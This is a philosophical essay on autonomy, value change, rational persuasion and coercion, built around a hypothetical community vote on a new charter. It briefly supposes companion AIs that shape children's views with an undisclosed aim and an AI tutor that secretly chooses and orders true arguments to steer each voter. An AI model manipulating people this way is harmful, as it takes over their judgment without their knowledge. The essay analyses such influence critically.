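Gerald Dworkin kept the idea of endorsement and added a condition on how a person comes to endorse her values. As Vice (1999) explains in *Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin requires both authenticity and *procedural independence*. A person's values are authentic if she identifies with them after critical reflection. She has procedural independence if nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Vice argues that people can meet both requirements and still clearly not be autonomous.

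The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion and "unacceptable social conditioning" among the things that destroy procedural independence, and says that such theories must spell these out. This is a problem for a guardian that wants to use autonomy to identify manipulation. If autonomous values are by definition unmanipulated values, the guardian must know what manipulation is before it can tell whether someone is autonomous.

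### How a value came about

A hypnotist could in principle implant a desire together with a wholehearted endorsement of it. Frankfurt's theory would then count the desire as the victim's own, which most people find hard to believe. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) therefore looks at how a desire developed.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. Minimal rationality requires only, roughly, that her beliefs do not openly contradict one another and that her preferences are not circular.

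By these conditions, Leah's departure was probably autonomous, because she watched the desire to leave develop and went on reading. The desire to return fails the first condition, because she would have resisted its development if she had known what the letters were for. Frankfurt's verdict on both changes is the opposite. In a 2009 book, Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history. That test gives a less certain answer about the departure, since half of Leah wanted to be rid of the desire to leave. If she learns about the letters years later and says she is glad of them, one also has to decide whether that approval counts.

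Christman avoids asking whether a desire is reasonable by an outside standard, because he thinks that would detach autonomy from the judgments people actually make. For any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he says, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove her craving is a fairly ordinary example.

Mele also thinks that history matters. In a later book, *Autonomous Agents*, he imagines Ann, a philosopher who has made herself extremely hard-working, and her easy-going colleague Beth. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two women now have the same values and endorse them equally. If only Ann's values are her own, their present states of mind can't explain why. Mele thinks Beth's new values aren't her own because the brainwashing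 bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.

Brainwashing is a harder problem for historical theories when it lasts a lifetime. Christman himself objects to theories on which a person is autonomous if all her desires fit together, because someone can manipulate an entire life "coherently". He also argues, against the philosopher Robert Young, that severe enough conditioning could make people identify with a desire even after they learn where it came from.

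Paul Benson raises a similar objection to Christman. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who excels in her studies and has many friends, yet feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to achieve it. Benson thinks the norms of beauty are so deeply ingrained in her that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. Christman could answer that such deep conditioning inhibits self-reflection. That would be a good answer if she couldn't question the norms, but she may be able to question them and find nothing wrong.

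### Where first values come from

Everyone's first values come from influences they did not choose. Christman starts from this fact and writes that no person is "self-made". When Leah started to doubt the elders, she judged them by standards of honesty and fairness that she had mostly learned from her parents and the elders. Watson argues that people can reject some of their ends only from the standpoint of other ends they still accept. Autonomy can't require a person to have chosen all her values, because she would have needed some values to make the choice.

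A historical theory therefore needs to explain why some upbringings are compatible with autonomy and others aren't. The companion AIs in influence E, which had warmed people to the charter proposal since childhood, show how difficult this is. Their undisclosed aim doesn't clearly distinguish them from religious parents, who usually want their children to share their faith and use songs, stories and affection long before the children can understand what any of it is for. Mele's idea of bypassing someone's capacities doesn't clearly separate the two cases either, because a small child has few capacities to bypass.

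A more promising test may be whether an upbringing leaves the child able to reconsider its lessons later. Leah's evidently did, since she left. The voters in influence E might also pass, if they can imagine opposing the proposal and take arguments against it seriously. But this test makes the theory less about history, since it gives less weight to who shaped the child and more to what the adult can do.

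### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

In the fable that Jon Elster uses to explain *adaptive preferences*, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster distinguishes this from learning something new about grapes. The change happens unconsciously and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have.

Martha Nussbaum uses the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that come from lifelong habituation. She describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who found her husband's abuse painful and bad but thought of it as part of a woman's lot. Unlike Elster's fox, who once wanted the grapes, a person with this kind of adaptive preference may never have expected anything better.

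The philosopher Thomas Hill invented the Deferential Wife, the most discussed example of a contented servant in this literature. She wears what her husband likes, moves to another city for his career and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests of her own. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to have no mixed feelings about any of this, so she apparently counts as autonomous under Frankfurt's theory.

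Some procedural theorists accept such conclusions. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays with an abusive husband can be acting autonomously if she stays because of religious or moral norms she really cares about. Friedman grants that reflection under these conditions is less reliable. She also thinks that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy, though both can meet the threshold for autonomy.

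Adaptation could affect a whole electorate. Suppose rents in the charter society rise so far that few residents can live alone, and over twenty years residents come to value shared households and mutual duty. They may have discovered that they were lonely before, or, like the fox, they may have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Elster's distinction depends on the psychological cause of the change, which a voter may not know. Leah's return raises the same doubt, since she had found life outside lonely before she concluded that it was worse.

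### Recognising the right reasons

Responsibility seems to require that a person have created herself, which is impossible. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) proposes that it requires sanity instead. Her example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and comes to share his values completely. JoJo does what he wants and wholeheartedly approves of wanting it. Wolf argues that he is still neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

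Wolf's condition concerns an ability, so a person can meet it and still choose badly. If Leah was able to see the moral reasons for and against each way of life, both of her changes were autonomous, even if one was a mistake. If the community's training left her unable to see what anyone owed her, perhaps neither change was autonomous. Deciding which description fits requires a view about what the right reasons are. A guardian who used Wolf's standard would therefore have to know moral truths that the voters might be disputing.

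There is also some doubt about the example. Wolf relied on what she took to be people's ordinary reaction to JoJo, but David Faraci and David Shoemaker's *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports experimental data that do not seem to support her. The case may also conflate whether JoJo is to blame with whether his values are his own. His childhood plausibly makes him less blameworthy, but his cruelty could still be his own.

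Benson proposed a version that doesn't depend on objective moral truth. In his early work, a free agent must be able to understand the norms that apply to her conduct and use them to assess what to do. These norms come from the people and institutions she has concrete ties to. Leah's return may meet this standard better than her departure did, because at thirty-one she had lived by two sets of norms and could assess her choice by either. But the student in Benson's own example handles the norms of fashion very competently. To say that she lacks autonomy, one has to judge her by other norms, and Benson's theory doesn't explain where those come from.

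Benson later gave more weight to a sense of one's own worth. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. She comes to believe she is unstable because she trusts him and the medical establishment behind him. Benson holds that she can still reason well but has lost autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

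Westlund also connects autonomy with answering for oneself, but does not require a person to hold any particular values. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to respond to other people's criticism, and Westlund counts her as autonomous even if the critics never convince her. Leah might well pass this test after her return, but so might someone who has absorbed an oppressive norm so thoroughly that she defends it with complete confidence.

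### Ruling out some values by their content

*Strong substantive accounts* hold that some preferences can't be autonomous because of what they are preferences for, or because they rest on false norms. Stoljar defends such a view, starting from what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences based on false and oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. She discusses a study of women who took risks with contraception. These women may have weighed the costs and benefits with some care, so she locates the problem in the norms that determined how much weight they gave to each.

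On a strong substantive account, Leah's departure can be autonomous, but her return can't be if she returned because she accepted that women should obey. It doesn't matter that she was torn when she left and certain when she returned. These theories also explain why the Deferential Wife seems to lack autonomy although she is perfectly content. Hill attributes this to a moral failure of self-respect, since the wife doesn't treat herself as her husband's equal.

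Critics object that this disqualifies many devout and traditional people who know what they are doing. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and mobility, but they also value the propriety and standing it gives them. Narayan warns against treating such women as dupes of patriarchy. *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2020) raises an epistemological objection to Stoljar and to Anita Superson, who holds similar views. It distinguishes six ways a person's choice can relate to deformed desires, which suggests that an observer can't infer a lack of autonomy from the choice alone.

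In moral philosophy, a defender of the theory can reasonably reply that calling a life less than autonomous doesn't permit anyone to interfere with it. The reply is much weaker when a guardian uses the theory to decide whether someone's vote expressed free consent. The political theorist Monique Deveaux notes that people who defend contested customs, or women's right to practise them, rely on a thinner and more procedural idea of autonomy. Whether a guardian adopted that idea or the theory's, it would be using a standard that one side already favours.

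### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana thinks all these theories pay too much attention to what goes on inside a person's head. In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) argues that autonomy requires certain relations between a person and the people around her. Her 2006 book describes autonomy as actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of one's life. On this view, a serf whose lord controls his daily life lacks autonomy, no matter how carefully he has reflected on the arrangement or how much he approves of it.

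In Oshana's theory, autonomy depends mainly on how someone lives over time. Leah therefore became more autonomous when she left and gave up much of her autonomy when she went back, because the elders again decide where she works. If we instead consider how much control she had when she made each decision, her return was more autonomous than her departure. She decided to leave while she was under the elders' authority and decided to return after twelve years of running her own life. Her return can therefore be described as a fairly autonomous person choosing a life with little autonomy.

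Critics often say such theories invite paternalism, because they let outsiders declare people unfree even when those people say they are content. Oshana accepts that her account is "perfectionist" in a sense, in that it favours some ways of living over others, but she thinks other considerations can outweigh autonomy. Humphries (2025) defends accounts like hers in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

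A guardian also has reason to be cautious about applying Oshana's theory to individual votes. If serfs cannot give free consent because of their circumstances, their vote to abolish serfdom is as doubtful as a vote to keep it. A guardian that discounted such votes could prevent people from using the ballot to escape the conditions that made them unfree. It would be safer to use Oshana's conditions to justify improving people's circumstances before a vote than to justify discounting their votes afterwards.

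Narayan's own standard is much less demanding. She would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without literal coercion by others. This standard would protect Leah both times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests such a minimal conception may suit relations between citizens and the state. But it would also cover nearly everyone the companion AIs influenced, since those voters are healthy adults and nobody forced them.

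In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen doubts that the division between content-neutral and substantive theories is clear. He argues that in liberal societies we should ask whether reasonable people can accept the values that a theory of autonomy implies. That seems a better question for a guardian than whether its theory is perfectly neutral. But it may be hard to answer when a society is voting on how to rank independence against communal duty, because the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether Leah was freer when she left or when she came home.

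## Whether reasons can change values

Leah left her community after two years of secret reading, and on most theories of autonomy, reading is a respectable way to change one's mind. This assumes that a book can give someone a reason to care about something new. If it can't, nobody ever rationally persuades anyone about basic values, and a guardian that accepts only rational persuasion would have to reject every value revision. Philosophers have disagreed about whether reasons can change basic values since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century.

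The case of Tomas, a voter in the charter society, shows why it matters whether reasons can change values. Tomas values his independence above everything else and plans to vote against the proposal. On Sunday he hears a sermon on the Good Samaritan that makes the wounded stranger very vivid to him. On Monday a colleague points out that Tomas thinks he must look after his ageing mother, although he never agreed to. The colleague argues that Tomas therefore already believes in one duty he didn't choose, and may have others. A month later Tomas goes to the revival out of curiosity, and the next morning he cares about his neighbours as he never did before.

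### Four views of what reasoning can do

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but our wants come from our passions. A passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. The colleague's argument can therefore show Tomas what he already cares about, but it can't oblige him to care about anyone else. He could love his mother and feel nothing for strangers without making a mistake. On this view, the new feelings he gets from the sermon and the revival are effects of an influence, not conclusions from reasons.

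Hume would not have thought less of the sermon for changing values by something other than reason, because he traced morality itself to sentiment. He did allow that someone may need to reason a good deal before feeling the appropriate sentiment. But on his view, the guardian can't object to brainwashing just because it changes basic values by something other than reason, since sermons and conversions do too, so something else must make brainwashing worse.

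Bernard Williams, in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), gave deliberation a larger role. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from his current motives, which include desires, loyalties, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things. Deliberation can correct false beliefs and use imagination. The sermon might therefore be rational persuasion. If Tomas already had some sympathy that the story extended to strangers, the preacher helped him find a reason he had all along. If he had no such sympathy or other motive to start from, she was wrong to tell him he had a reason.

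Williams later described how such a claim can become true. Blaming someone for ignoring a reason can help to give him that reason, if he wants the respect of the people who blame him. When a preacher tells the congregation that they know in their hearts what they owe their neighbours, her claim may be false of Tomas at first but become true of him during the sermon. Williams also accepted that there is often no definite answer about what sound deliberation could produce. Whether Tomas's conversion counts as a result of deliberation depends on how far imagination can take someone from his present motives and still be part of deliberation.

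Kantians don't think reasons depend on present motives in this way. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that a reason must be able to motivate a person insofar as she is rational, but that this doesn't limit reasons to what serves her existing desires. On this view, if the colleague's argument is sound but doesn't move Tomas, he may be failing to respond rationally. Kant distrusted oratory, and wrote that the art of using people's weaknesses for one's own purposes deserves no respect. He thought becoming good takes a kind of revolution in a person's character, but that the person has to bring it about himself, so fasting and song could at most give him an occasion to do so.

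For a realist such as Derek Parfit, the stranger's suffering is a reason to help him whatever Tomas wants. The sermon may then have drawn Tomas's attention to something that already mattered. John McDowell, answering Williams in 1995, argued that someone can come to see such a reason without deliberating, through a good upbringing or something like a conversion, even where no argument would have worked. If McDowell is right, the revival may have given Tomas a better grasp of his reasons without offering him an argument. It may also have deluded him. To tell which, we would have to know how strong his neighbours' claims on him really are.

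These differences affect even a careful definition of rational persuasion. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) say that one person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if she brings it about only by giving him reasons for it, he adopts it because he recognises some of those reasons, and she intends all of this. They offer these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so that the definition covers only cases nobody would dispute. A reason, for them, is a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, and they stay neutral on what "counting in favour" amounts to. That suits their purpose, but it leaves open whether the colleague gave Tomas a fact that counts in favour of communal duty. A Humean would say this depends on what Tomas cares about, and a realist would say it depends on what communal duty is worth.

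### Values that no one can know in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone could rationally choose to become a vampire. In her example, your friends have all become vampires and say it is wonderful. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and the change will also alter what you care about. Paul calls experiences with both features transformative, and her everyday example is having a first child.

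Under the usual theory of rational choice, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. A prospective parent can't do this because she doesn't know what value to give to having a child. Her preferences now may also conflict with those she will have afterwards. Other parents can tell her how it went for them, which is surely some evidence, but the experience has changed them too. Similarly, the vampires would be just as enthusiastic about being vampires if the bite's only effect were to produce that enthusiasm.

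Paul suggests that people can choose or refuse such an experience based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. This may be good enough for someone choosing only for herself, but it is much less convincing as a justification to others who must live with the result. A minority that loses some of its independence under the revised charter could fairly object that the majority's curiosity gives them no reason to accept the loss.

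Each view of reasons has trouble here. A Humean can't use Tomas's present desires to work out how good a life of mutual duty would be for him, and deliberation as Williams describes it is limited by what Tomas can imagine. Kantians and realists can say he has reasons that he doesn't yet appreciate. But rational persuasion offers people reasons they can assess, and Tomas can't fully assess these until he has changed.

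Some people hope that AI will make deliberation about values easier by working out in advance what we would come to value. Stefan Torges, in a 2026 essay for Forethought, separates learning, which means getting more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides. An AI system might simulate someone's reflection and report that she would end up caring most about a certain crystalline structure. Hearing this would not make her care about it. Torges thinks only going through the reflection would. He thinks some of this gap between learning and becoming remains even if there are moral facts, because a person can learn a fact without being moved by it, unless grasping moral facts is overwhelmingly motivating. The report might still be evidence about what is worth valuing, but different ways of simulating reflection may give different answers, and Torges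 sees no privileged way to choose among them.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards values they don't yet grasp. Someone might take a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in it that she can't hear yet. She may need to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony. Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class "proleptic". One side of it makes sense to the student now, and she will fully understand the other only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. A theory of choice that considers only a person's preferences at a single moment will miss this. Callard still thinks the process is rational, because it is a way of learning to value something.

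Callard's account of aspiration fits many of the changes people are proudest of, but it also fits the early stages of joining a cult. A recruit can have an inkling of something important, and his teachers will assure him that he'll understand it later. He can't easily tell a value he hasn't grasped yet from one that isn't there. Callard's answer depends on there being something to learn, so an observer can call the recruit's progress learning only if they agree that the cult has found something of value. If sincere effort were enough, the observer would have to count him as an aspirant whatever the cult taught.

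### Taking part in the change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, draws on both Paul and Callard but wants a test that does not require judging the new values. She describes three people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel at first, but he suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos about it, and becomes obsessed within a few weeks.

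In Ammann's account, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it herself and can "course-correct", which means slowing, stopping or redirecting the process. Daniel could have given up at any point, whereas the cult took that ability from Elsa. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody used force, but Finley began passively, the company's commercial interests shaped the algorithm, and such feeds can become compulsive. Ammann presents this account as a starting point, allowing that legitimacy may come in degrees and saying she has yet to test the idea on parenting and education.

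People who disagree about reasons can still agree on how to apply much of the account, which is an advantage for a guardian. A Humean and a Kantian can both ask whether Tomas could have walked out of the revival. The answer depends largely on ordinary facts, such as whether the organisers kept the doors open and what happened to people who left early.

One reader objected that some good changes have to be irreversible for a while, just as stopping halfway across a hanging bridge may be the most dangerous thing to do. Ammann thought the objection had merit but was wary of approving a change because some wiser future self would endorse it, since there may be several such selves and we don't know what they would accept. She also admits that her standard will rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless everyone affected could back out. She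 thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse, though blocking legitimate change is also a serious harm.

Sudden conversions are also a problem for Ammann's test. Saint Paul seems to have had little chance to slow his conversion on the road to Damascus. Many converts say that something seized them, and some people say the same about grief or falling in love. These changes look doubtful by the test, even if nobody did anything wrong to bring them about. A child's first values look even more doubtful, since a small child steers very little of her upbringing.

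A more serious difficulty is that a skilled influencer, knowing that people trust conclusions they reach themselves, can arrange for them to take part. Leah could have stopped reading her cousins' letters at any time, and she took every step back to the community herself, but the elders had planned it that way. Finley, too, can still close the app after a month, but no longer wants to. If only the ability to stop matters, nothing has gone wrong. If we ask instead whether Finley would have stopped at the start, knowing where the process led, we let the earlier Finley overrule the later one. This brings back Paul's problem, that neither self has an obvious claim to decide.

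Ammann's test therefore seems more useful for detecting bad changes than for confirming good ones. If people could not leave, slow down or hear the other side, that is strong evidence against a change of values, whereas eager participation is fairly weak evidence in its favour.

### Sound arguments that wrong the listener

Mitchell and Douglas argue that someone who only gives reasons can still disrespect her listener, though many people think she can't because he remains free to make up his own mind. They list five features that plausibly make an influence wrong: it interferes with someone's autonomy, leads him into a mistake, treats him as less than an equal, harms him, or comes from someone with no standing to exert it. They then look for cases of rational persuasion that have these features. Each such case is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning wrong unless something more important justifies it.

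Mitchell and Douglas take their first case from Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs in a conservative neighbourhood hit by recession and does not mention his support for gay rights. He saves that for a gay and lesbian lobbying group, but doesn't tell them about his planned cuts to medical research. Mills thought this acceptable, because no one can cover every issue at every event. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses his topics to win votes, not by what each audience considers important, and that his listeners may take his silence on other issues to mean that he has nothing important to say about them.

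Another case concerns who has the standing to offer reasons. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and isn't sure whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, presses her with good but unsolicited arguments. If Alice speaks too soon, she gets in the way of Bertha's thinking. If she speaks after Bertha has decided, she may only cause anxiety and self-doubt. A close friend could say the same things without wronging Bertha.

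A person can also deceive someone with reasons that are all true. Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it is a weekday, that the shop normally opens at this hour and that the sign in the window lists this opening time, but she never says that the shop is open.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers people who sincerely believe what they argue for. For example, Anna is defending her pro-choice view to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him hesitate. She thinks he would be wrong to hesitate, so she deliberately leaves them out, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect this. Breakey calls this rational manipulation.

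He gives three main reasons for thinking that Anna wrongs Bob: Bob did not consent to an argument on these terms, Anna replaced his judgment about what is relevant with her own without telling him, and if Bob acts on the belief, his choice is less his own. Bob may also abandon his new belief if he finds out what she left out. Anna, in turn, loses the chance to have Bob correct her if she is mistaken. In a society that is revising its values, this could be the most damaging effect.

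Breakey doesn't think people have to mention everything they know. Nobody has unlimited time, and a speaker may lead with the points she considers strongest. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers expect a salesperson to be one-sided. Breakey also allows more leeway in teaching children, and perhaps in rare emergencies. These exceptions make the view more plausible, but they also exempt much of politics, where voters expect advocates to leave things out.

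### A much more skilled arguer

The AI tutor in influence B secretly tailors sound arguments to each voter. Suppose there are 40 true considerations relevant to the charter proposal and a voter has time for 12. The tutor can choose among more than five billion sets of 12 and present each set in about 480 million orders. A human campaigner also selects arguments, but she has to guess what will work. A much better arguer might know that one sequence would lead a voter to say yes and another would lead the same voter to say no.

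If both sequences exist, the quality of the arguments doesn't explain how she votes. Every argument she heard may have been sound, and she may have understood each one, but the tutor determined the result by choosing the sequence. Torges describes something similar with predictions. Suppose a person would grow cynical if an AI system told her she will, and generous if it told her that instead. Either prediction would turn out to be accurate, so the system determines which she becomes by choosing which prediction to give her.

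Mitchell and Douglas's analysis fits the tutor quite well. They point out that online tools can reach a chosen audience very precisely, and a tutor that talks to each voter separately is about as precise as possible. Voters at two different rallies can at least compare what the politician said. A tutor that is available as soon as a voter has a question may also make Alice's mistake regularly, by offering arguments before the voter has had time to think.

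But good teachers also choose their examples to suit the pupil, so much depends on why the examples were chosen, as in Klenk's account of manipulation. Breakey lets a speaker put first the points she thinks do most to show whether her conclusion is true. That does not cover a tutor that puts first whatever has the greatest effect. Lack of time is also a poor excuse, because only the voter is short of it. The tutor could even mention every consideration eventually but leave the inconvenient ones until the voter had made up her mind. Breakey says that a fact buried in the fine print still counts as suppressed if someone put it there to suppress it, and the same seems true of a fact held back until it no longer matters.

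Disclosure would help. If the tutor told voters it was arguing for one side, they would have a compelling reason to expect omissions, and by Breakey's definition it would no longer be manipulating them. But they would still face an arguer far better than themselves. Knowing this, a voter could consult a second tutor on the other side, but she might then agree with whichever she heard first.

The guardian could easily make Anna's mistake too. Breakey warns that a state authority set up to suppress falsehoods may start suppressing truths that it thinks will mislead people, and then truths that are merely inconvenient. A guardian that edits the official summary of arguments before the vote would face the same temptation. It might leave out a true story about a cruel commune because it expected voters to give the story too much weight. But the story can mislead them about communal duty only if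 some amount of weight is right, and Hume, Williams, Kant and Parfit would disagree about what makes an amount right, or whether anything does.

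## Informed, coerced and engineered consent

Doctors and medical researchers need people's consent to operate or experiment on them, so they have spent decades working out when consent is valid. A guardian that has to certify a whole electorate's consent could reasonably start with the medical criteria.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, a hospital or court treats consent as effective because somebody followed the required steps. In the second, consent is an *autonomous authorization*, which a patient gives if she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others.

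To authorize something is to take on some responsibility for it and give another person the right to proceed, which is more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't authorized it, and neither has a patient who simply obeys her doctor. By this standard, a voter who ticks "yes" because her whole street is doing so may have assented to a new charter without authorizing it.

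Either kind of consent can occur without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks carefully and agrees to give her twin sister a kidney, but her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent isn't legally effective. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient hadn't.

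Institutions can enforce rules about forms and waiting periods much more easily than they can find out what somebody understood. Faden and Beauchamp accept this, but they judge the rules by how well they secure autonomous authorizations. They also reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, while granting that social contract theories of government rely on a similar idea. A charter's requirement of "free and informed" deliberation seems to call for actual understanding and freedom from control, not just compliance with procedure, so its guardian has to ask how much of each is enough.

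### How much understanding, and how much control

In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress say that an act is either intentional or not, whereas understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Somebody therefore has to choose a cut-off for each. They think the right cut-off depends on what the decision is for, and so will differ between having surgery, choosing a university and hiring an employee. They also want the everyday choices of competent people to meet the cut-offs. Walker, in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, describes these as criteria that "normal choosers" can easily meet.

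A low bar makes sense in a hospital because somebody else decides for a patient who fails the test, and it makes sense in politics for much the same reason. To get some evidence that voters understand the charter proposal, the guardian could ask a sample of them ten questions, but it would have to choose a pass mark and the questions. Choosing the questions is more awkward because voters disagree about what matters. A voter who judges the proposal by its costs will think everyone should know how it affects taxes, while one who believes God requires mutual duty may consider taxes irrelevant. Officials in the American South once used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, which is a good reason not to let the guardian make such questions a condition for voting.

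Control raises the same difficulty. Beauchamp and Childress don't treat every influence as controlling, and they think people can autonomously accept an authority. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion because of his church's doctrine still makes his own choice. If his religious upbringing disqualified him, they argue, many choices we base on our confidence in institutions would also be unworthy of respect. This seems right, and it would protect most people at the revival in influence C. But they add that authority and autonomy can conflict when the authority hasn't been properly presented or accepted, and a guardian would need to know what "properly" means for a preacher.

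### Threats, offers and baselines

Coercion looks easier to identify. A robber who says "your money or your life" hasn't obtained consent. Most recent discussion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion summarizes his account, one person coerces another if he aims to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her that he will make doing it worse for her, and she refrains partly to avoid that. Most writers think only threats can coerce, because an offer adds to a person's options.

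Threats and offers can have the same form. "I will do this if and only if you do that" fits both a robbery and a sale. A threat, unlike an offer, is a proposal to make someone worse off, so telling the two apart requires a point of comparison, which philosophers call the *baseline*. The baseline may be what would normally happen or what the person is owed.

Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day for no reason, then one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with a normal day, because the slave gains, but a threat when compared with what he is owed, which is not to be a slave at all. Most people think a slave who complies was coerced, which favours the moral baseline.

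In a contrasting case from Nozick, a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, supposes that the dealer is morally required not to supply drugs. By that standard, the dealer is offering something extra. Nozick called the proposal a threat because the addict can normally buy the dose for money alone.

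Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. That gives the expected answer in both cases, but Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. If they always matter, an electricity company that says it will cut off a customer for not paying is coercing her if she would like free power.

Suppose a charitable co-operative in the charter society has given every household a food parcel each winter for ten years. Before the vote, it announces that this year it will give parcels only to households that publicly pledge to vote yes.

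| Proposal | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what the person is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Robber: your money or your life | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner: do this and I won't beat you | Offer | Threat |
| Dealer: pay and also do this | Threat | Offer |
| Co-operative: pledge and get a parcel | Threat | Threat if neighbours owe one another support, offer if they don't |

The voters are deciding, more or less, whether neighbours owe one another support. By the moral baseline, people who believe in communal duty should regard the announcement as a threat, although it helps their side. People who think nobody owes anybody a parcel should regard it as an offer. They could still object to vote-buying, but as bribery rather than coercion.

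Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* gives the most influential moralized account, a two-part test. First, the proposer must indicate that if the other person refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer thinks the second part also requires a moral judgment. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but we might not say the same if the demand were to commit murder.

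A household with a full larder could refuse the co-operative's parcel, so its case would fail the second part of the test whatever its neighbours owed it. The neighbours in influence D, who drop friends over the vote, probably aren't coercing anyone by Wertheimer's standard, since nobody has a right to another person's friendship. John Stuart Mill might have disagreed, since he wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that social stigma often did more than legal penalties to keep people silent.

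Zimmerman objects to building rights into the definition of coercion. Socialists and defenders of markets have long argued over whether workers who must take a bad job or starve are coerced, and both sides have assumed that coercion would count against the system because it undermines freedom. If we had to settle who has which rights before calling anything coercion, we would already have decided what they are arguing about. Zimmerman instead asks what the person's situation would be if the proposer weren't holding her back. If an employer offers very low wages to destitute people on an island after stopping them from building boats, Zimmerman thinks his offer is coercive. If he merely found them there, he may be exploiting them rather than coercing them.

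Joel Feinberg tried to avoid baselines by measuring the pressure a person feels. By his account, the threat of a pat on the back can coerce someone who has a dire fear of pats. In any case, the guardian would gain less from a neutral definition than it might hope. Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports that defenders of such definitions often admit that they can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent, and that explaining it may need a value judgment. On a neutral account, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is using coercion, but we still have to ask what follows from that.

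A threat also has to be bad enough. Zimmerman requires that complying be better for the victim than refusing and suffering the harm, by at least some threshold, *n*. The difference is enormous for the robber's victim, but only about a dollar for someone told to hand over $199 or have ink thrown on a $200 white blazer. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about the blazer case and doubts that much precision is possible. Kiener adds that the threshold may vary with the purpose. A threat to break someone's windows is wrong, but it may not invalidate her consent to a contract if she could have refused and claimed compensation for the glass.

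### Engineering consent

An interested party can often avoid threats by starting early enough. The phrase "engineering of consent" comes from Edward Bernays, an American pioneer of public relations, who meant it favourably. Walter Lippmann had written of the "manufacture of consent" in 1922. Bernays's 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent* described using scientific principles and tried practices to get people to support ideas and programmes. He argued that people in a small society usually knew their leaders personally, but a leader in a large modern democracy can succeed only by mastering the techniques of communication. Bernays had already claimed in *Manipulating Public Opinion* (1928) that a manipulator who teaches the public "how to ask for what it wants" protects it from his own possible aggressiveness.

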